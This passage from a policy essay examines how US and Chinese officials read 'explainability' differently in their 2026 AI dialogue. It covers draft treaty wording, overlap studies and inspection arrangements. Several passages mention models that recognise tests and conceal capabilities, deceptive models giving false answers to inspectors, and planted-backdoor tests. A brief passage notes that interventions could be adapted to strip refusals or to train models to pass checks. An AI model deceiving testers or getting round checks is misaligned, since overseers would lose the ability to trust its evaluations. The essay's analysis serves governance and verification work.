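Open weights also limit what the checks can achieve. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its monitors and fine-tune it as often as they like, so the copy in use may differ from the one the developer examined. With the coding model, customers could still protect themselves by checking all generated code, whichever copy of the model wrote it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) specifically addresses open-weight models. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai.

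## What the difference in meaning implies for international dialogue

Two governments negotiating in different languages have fewer chances to work out what explainability requires than regulators and companies in one country, who can do so as they go along. The governments might agree on a sentence about explainability and discover only after an accident that each expected it to require different evidence. The United States and China agreed on a formal dialogue about AI in September 2026, so this risk is now practical.

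### One sentence, two kinds of evidence

Suppose negotiators settle on this invented sentence:

> Both sides will improve the explainability of advanced AI systems to keep them safe and controllable.

The Chinese version of a joint statement might be 双方将提高先进人工智能系统的可解释性，确保其安全可控 ("The two sides will improve the explainability of advanced AI systems and ensure that they are safe and controllable"). Neither delegation would find much to object to, because Chinese principles have used most of these words since 2019, and NIST and the OECD also endorse explainability.

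The first delegation takes the sentence to be about accountability, so it tells companies at home to keep logs, record model versions and name a responsible party for each product. The second takes it to be about safety verification, and expects developers to check their models for hidden behaviour before release. Either country could send either delegation. An American official who works with NIST's guidance might well lead the first, and a Chinese scientist who studies deception in AI might well lead the second.

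Suppose that the coding model from the earlier examples has customers in both countries, and an intruder exploits a weakness that the model inserted. The first government produces the logs within a day, identifies the version and names the company. As it reads the agreement, it has done everything it promised. The second government asks for the results of the pre-release examination, and there are none. It concludes that the first government broke the agreement, while the first thinks the second is inventing obligations. Both acted in good faith, but they will trust each other less in the next negotiation.

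A better draft would replace the shared word with the evidence that each side owes:

1. Before releasing a model above an agreed level of capability, its developer will test whether the model behaves differently when the developer suppresses its internal recognition of tests. The developer will also search for backdoors, using a method that it has tried on planted ones.
2. The developer will state in advance which results would delay the release. It will give its own government a full report, including how many planted backdoors it missed, and that government will send the other a summary.
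3. After a serious incident, the developer will trace the fault to a model version and a responsible company. Its government will pass this on within 72 hours.

The first two items require safety verification, and the third requires accountability. The Chinese text could call them 模型内部检查 (examination of a model's internals) and 事故追溯 (tracing of incidents), and leave out 可解释性. A delegation that wanted only traceability would see that the first two items go beyond it, and could refuse them. A refusal would look worse in a press release than the original sentence, but both governments would know what they had and hadn't agreed to.

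The rewrite also makes clear some questions that were hard to see in the original. Negotiators would have to define a serious incident, choose the level of capability, and decide what happens if a developer releases a model despite a bad result.

### What governments signed, and what scientists signed

The best-known government text is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both China and the United States signed. It lists explainability as a concern, along with others such as transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a separate warning in the declaration about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in frontier AI. The declaration attributes such problems partly to capabilities that people don't fully understand, but it doesn't propose explainability as a remedy.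 TC260 separated opacity from loss of control in a similar way ten months later, so the separation isn't unique to China.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is a government text only in a looser sense, because it isn't a treaty. It calls for more research on interpretability and then for ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, so a reader could give "interpretability" either meaning, as with the earlier Chinese principles.

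The official English version of the plan translates 可解释性 as "interpretability", whereas TC260's English versions translate it as "explainability". A foreign reader who compared only the English texts might think that China had moved from wanting reasons for decisions to wanting research on model internals.

Scientists have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, who speak for themselves and not for their governments. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI systems. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous replication and the deception of regulators among them. Concern about deceiving regulators is close to the worry behind safety verification.

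In Shanghai in July 2025, participants in the same series of dialogues asked developers for safety assurances before deployment and called for verifiable red lines on how systems behave. But a red line on behaviour doesn't specify whether the evidence that a system complies should come from its outputs or its internals.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which came out of a conference of researchers, sets priorities for work on assessing, building and controlling AI systems. It includes interpretability among its research topics and argues that even competitors can gain from sharing some kinds of safety research.

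The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of evidence by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It also points out that when AI agents act more autonomously, people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance"), by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), relays this second point.

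Scientists can probably agree on more than governments can, because signing a statement does not commit anyone to opening a model to inspection. Scientists' statements give diplomats wording that specialists in both countries accept, but they are much weaker evidence that either government would accept the obligations they describe.

### How far the two countries' own documents overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in Chinese and American documents written mainly for domestic audiences. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and sorted 430 quotations by the risk or governance method they concerned. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap between the countries on each subject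 as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved any disagreements through discussion.

| Subject | Overlap | What the two sides share, and where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users about a system | Strong | Both want users to have information about the system and its outputs |
| Interpretability and explainability | Moderate | Both consider them important, but US documents are more optimistic about using them in governance |
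| Model evaluations | Moderate | Both want tests before and after release, but test for different things |
| Adversarial testing | Moderate | Both require it, but the US focuses on the most capable general models |
| Information disclosure as a governance method | Weak | Their understanding or emphasis mostly differs |

Chinese documents tended to present opacity as an inherent problem of AI. The company SenseTime, for example, wrote of an "interpretability risk". Siddiqui and colleagues add that Chinese organisations don't necessarily think the problem is unsolvable, and that China's industry ministry had connected interpretability to new governance methods.

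The study puts interpretability and explainability in a single category. A document that calls for reasons for a refused loan and one that calls for a study of a model's activations could both count as support for that category. A negotiator therefore can't tell from the rating of "moderate overlap" whether the two countries want the same evidence.

The findings on evaluations show how such a gap can arise. Both countries wanted tests before release. The US documents called for testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a network, while the nearest Chinese test grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as prohibited content. A model that refused every forbidden question would do well on the Chinese test, but the result would reveal little about how much the model could help a chemist who got past the refusals.

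The study also predates most of the documents that matter here, as the researchers finished their analysis in June 2024, three months before Framework 1.0. Many of the US quotations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The researchers didn't calculate a formal measure of how consistently they had sorted the quotations. Their ratings are a reasonable guide to which subjects are worth raising, but not to what either government would accept today.

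### The US-China dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The United States and China announced the same agreement under different names. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean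 AI far beyond human ability, so the American text, read literally, might not cover any of today's incidents.

The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. But Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said Beijing "respects the US side's wording" and kept using "AI" in its own statement. This difference has probably done little harm, because everyone can see it and knows what the other side means. Explainability is riskier because both texts would appear to mean the same thing.

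Testing was on the American list of topics for the November talks. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also mentioned keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't mention explainability, interpretability or model internals. "Evaluating" could include examining a model's activations, as it does for Anthropic, but it could equally mean using question banks. Exchanging best practices also wouldn't commit either side to following them.

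A Chinese preview had different priorities. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China Will Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue"), cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. The author, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three likely directions:

- The two sides would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including which model behaviours count as serious loss of control.
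- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what follows if one side fails to report.
- They would put AI governance in a wider framework, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

None of these mentions explainability or testing before release. The second is mostly about what happens after something has gone wrong. The first could lead to safety verification, because once governments agreed on what serious loss of control looks like, they could ask developers to check for it. But the account would define such loss of control by what a model does, so behavioural tests would be the natural way to check.

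The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also expected notification of incidents, not comprehensive governance or technological cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. For the coding model, the threshold could be an actual break-in or the discovery of the weakness before anyone had used it, and only the second would give the other country time to protect itself.

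Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders gathered on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

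United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Officials were preparing it within the framework of the trade consultations, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who are both responsible for economic policy, had led the September session. The trade setting makes precise wording more important, since few trade negotiators would notice that "explainability" can require two different kinds of work.

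Three days before the session, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would go further than Bessent's best practices, and the two sides would also have to decide what evidence a developer must provide.

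### Whether interpretability is safe to share

Countries might agree on joint research more easily than on obligations. The Fudan researchers say that work on evaluation systems, risk frameworks and incident reporting offers countries "低政治敏感性的切入点" (an entry point of low political sensitivity). Interpretability research seems to offer one too, because both countries gain if developers everywhere can find hidden faults.

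The main objection is that understanding a model can also help to improve it. An engineer who discovers why a network makes mistakes in long calculations can use that knowledge to build a stronger one. Some findings also help people who want to weaken safeguards. The kind of intervention that suppresses a model's recognition of tests could be adapted to suppress its refusal of dangerous requests. A developer who knows exactly how a check works can also train a model to pass it.

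In their 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues considered whether cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They concluded that research on verification mechanisms (ways to check whether someone is keeping an agreement) and on shared protocols (agreed procedures, such as one for running a safety test) may be suitable for cooperation. Their conclusion supports cooperation on particular projects more than on interpretability as a whole.

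The risk of a joint project depends on what it reveals beyond published work. Laboratories already publish a good deal of interpretability research, which a rival can read without an agreement. Access to an unreleased model, or to the methods a company uses to train it, would reveal much more.

American and Chinese teams could fairly safely run the planted-backdoor test together on models whose weights anyone can download. An American team could plant backdoors in a Chinese open model for a Chinese team to find, and then the teams would swap roles. Both countries would help design the test and learn how often the search methods fail, and neither would have to reveal a secret model. The results might not apply to the most capable closed models, where such testing is needed more.

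A technically safe subject can still be politically difficult. VOA reports that Trump doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, and a headline about joint AI research could be awkward for him even if the research used only old models. Unofficial channels may suit this work better. Tsinghua's CISS held separate dialogues on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich in February 2026. In the collection of essays that followed, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) ("Non-State Actors' Misuse of AI and Its Effects on International Security"), Lu Chuanying proposes joint tests of frontier models and mutual recognition of evaluation standards. Such tests would be considerably more sensitive than exchanging backdoors.

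So the claim that interpretability is low-risk holds for studies of public models and for common ways of reporting results, but not for everything called interpretability.

### Whether it could verify an agreement

Interpretability might also help governments check each other's promises. If both sides agreed not to release models that deceive their testers, an inspector would want evidence beyond a model's test answers, since a deceptive model could give false ones.

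But inspectors can't examine activations unless someone runs the model for them or gives them its weights. The three basic arrangements expose different things.

| Arrangement | What the inspector can check | What the developer exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector sends prompts and reads the answers | Behaviour | Only the outputs | The model may recognise the test |
| The developer runs the inspector's analysis on its own computers | Selected activations | Some details of the model's internals | The inspector must trust that the model and results are genuine |
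| The inspector receives the weights | Anything that current methods can reveal | The model itself | The inspector's government could copy the model or look for flaws to exploit |

The second arrangement looks like the best compromise, and its weakness has a partial remedy. The developer can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give it to the inspector in advance. If trusted equipment later calculated the same code for both the model being examined and the one in use, the inspector would know that they were the same. However, the developer might also be using undeclared fine-tuned copies, and the governments would still have to agree on equipment that both trusted.

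Siddiqui and colleagues found that preventing the theft of model weights is a goal in both countries' documents. This shared concern would make the third arrangement very hard to accept. It might also complicate the second, because each government would worry about what the other's inspectors could learn on site.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so American researchers can already examine them without an agreement. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed, so Chinese researchers have less access in return. An agreement that allowed inspection only of published weights would give the United States little that it lacks, and would give China no information about the models that probably concern it most.

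Even with full access, an inspector couldn't certify that a model had no hidden tendencies, so an agreement could realistically require only specified checks with a known failure rate.

Examining a model's internals is the wrong way to verify some promises. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, for example, is about what people do. The Fudan researchers argue that governments must show that human control of a system is "可信且具有实际效力" (credible and effective in practice), not just declare it. They note that people nominally in charge often do little more than give formal approval. An inspector would learn more from how long officers had to decide and how often they rejected the system's advice than from the network's activations. Military secrecy would make even that evidence hard to get.

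### Translation or interest

Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is only about translation, in which case a good glossary would solve it. 可解释性 covers both meanings, official translators have translated it in two ways, and the Fudan report uses the idea in both senses. In one passage, the researchers recommend 可解释人工智能 (explainable AI) to make algorithms more transparent and traceable and to preserve final human control. In another, they warn that the black box prevents people from discovering whether a model is deceiving them. A Chinese delegation could use the report to defend either reading of the draft sentence.

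The difference in meaning also exists within each country. A Chinese regulator and an American one may understand each other on explainability better than either understands a safety researcher from their own country.

Translation explains only some of the differences. Siddiqui and colleagues found that some Chinese documents put more obvious pressure on companies to be responsible to their users, an emphasis largely missing from the US texts they compared. China wants more countries involved in AI governance, whereas Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that competition also complicates any cooperation, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be near the limit of what the relationship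 allows.

Both governments also have an interest in secrecy. Each would like evidence about the other's most capable models but is unlikely to welcome inspectors looking at its own. A vague promise of explainability suits them both because it requires little of them and reveals nothing about their models.

The rewritten draft gives negotiators a way to tell the two explanations apart. If a delegation objects to the word "explainability" but accepts the three items, the problem was translation. If it understands the items and still rejects the first two, it may be protecting company secrets, worried about the cost, or unwilling to let a foreign government influence its releases. Negotiators could then offer a specific concession, such as a less detailed summary for the other government or a higher capability threshold, which they could not do while both sides believed they already agreed.
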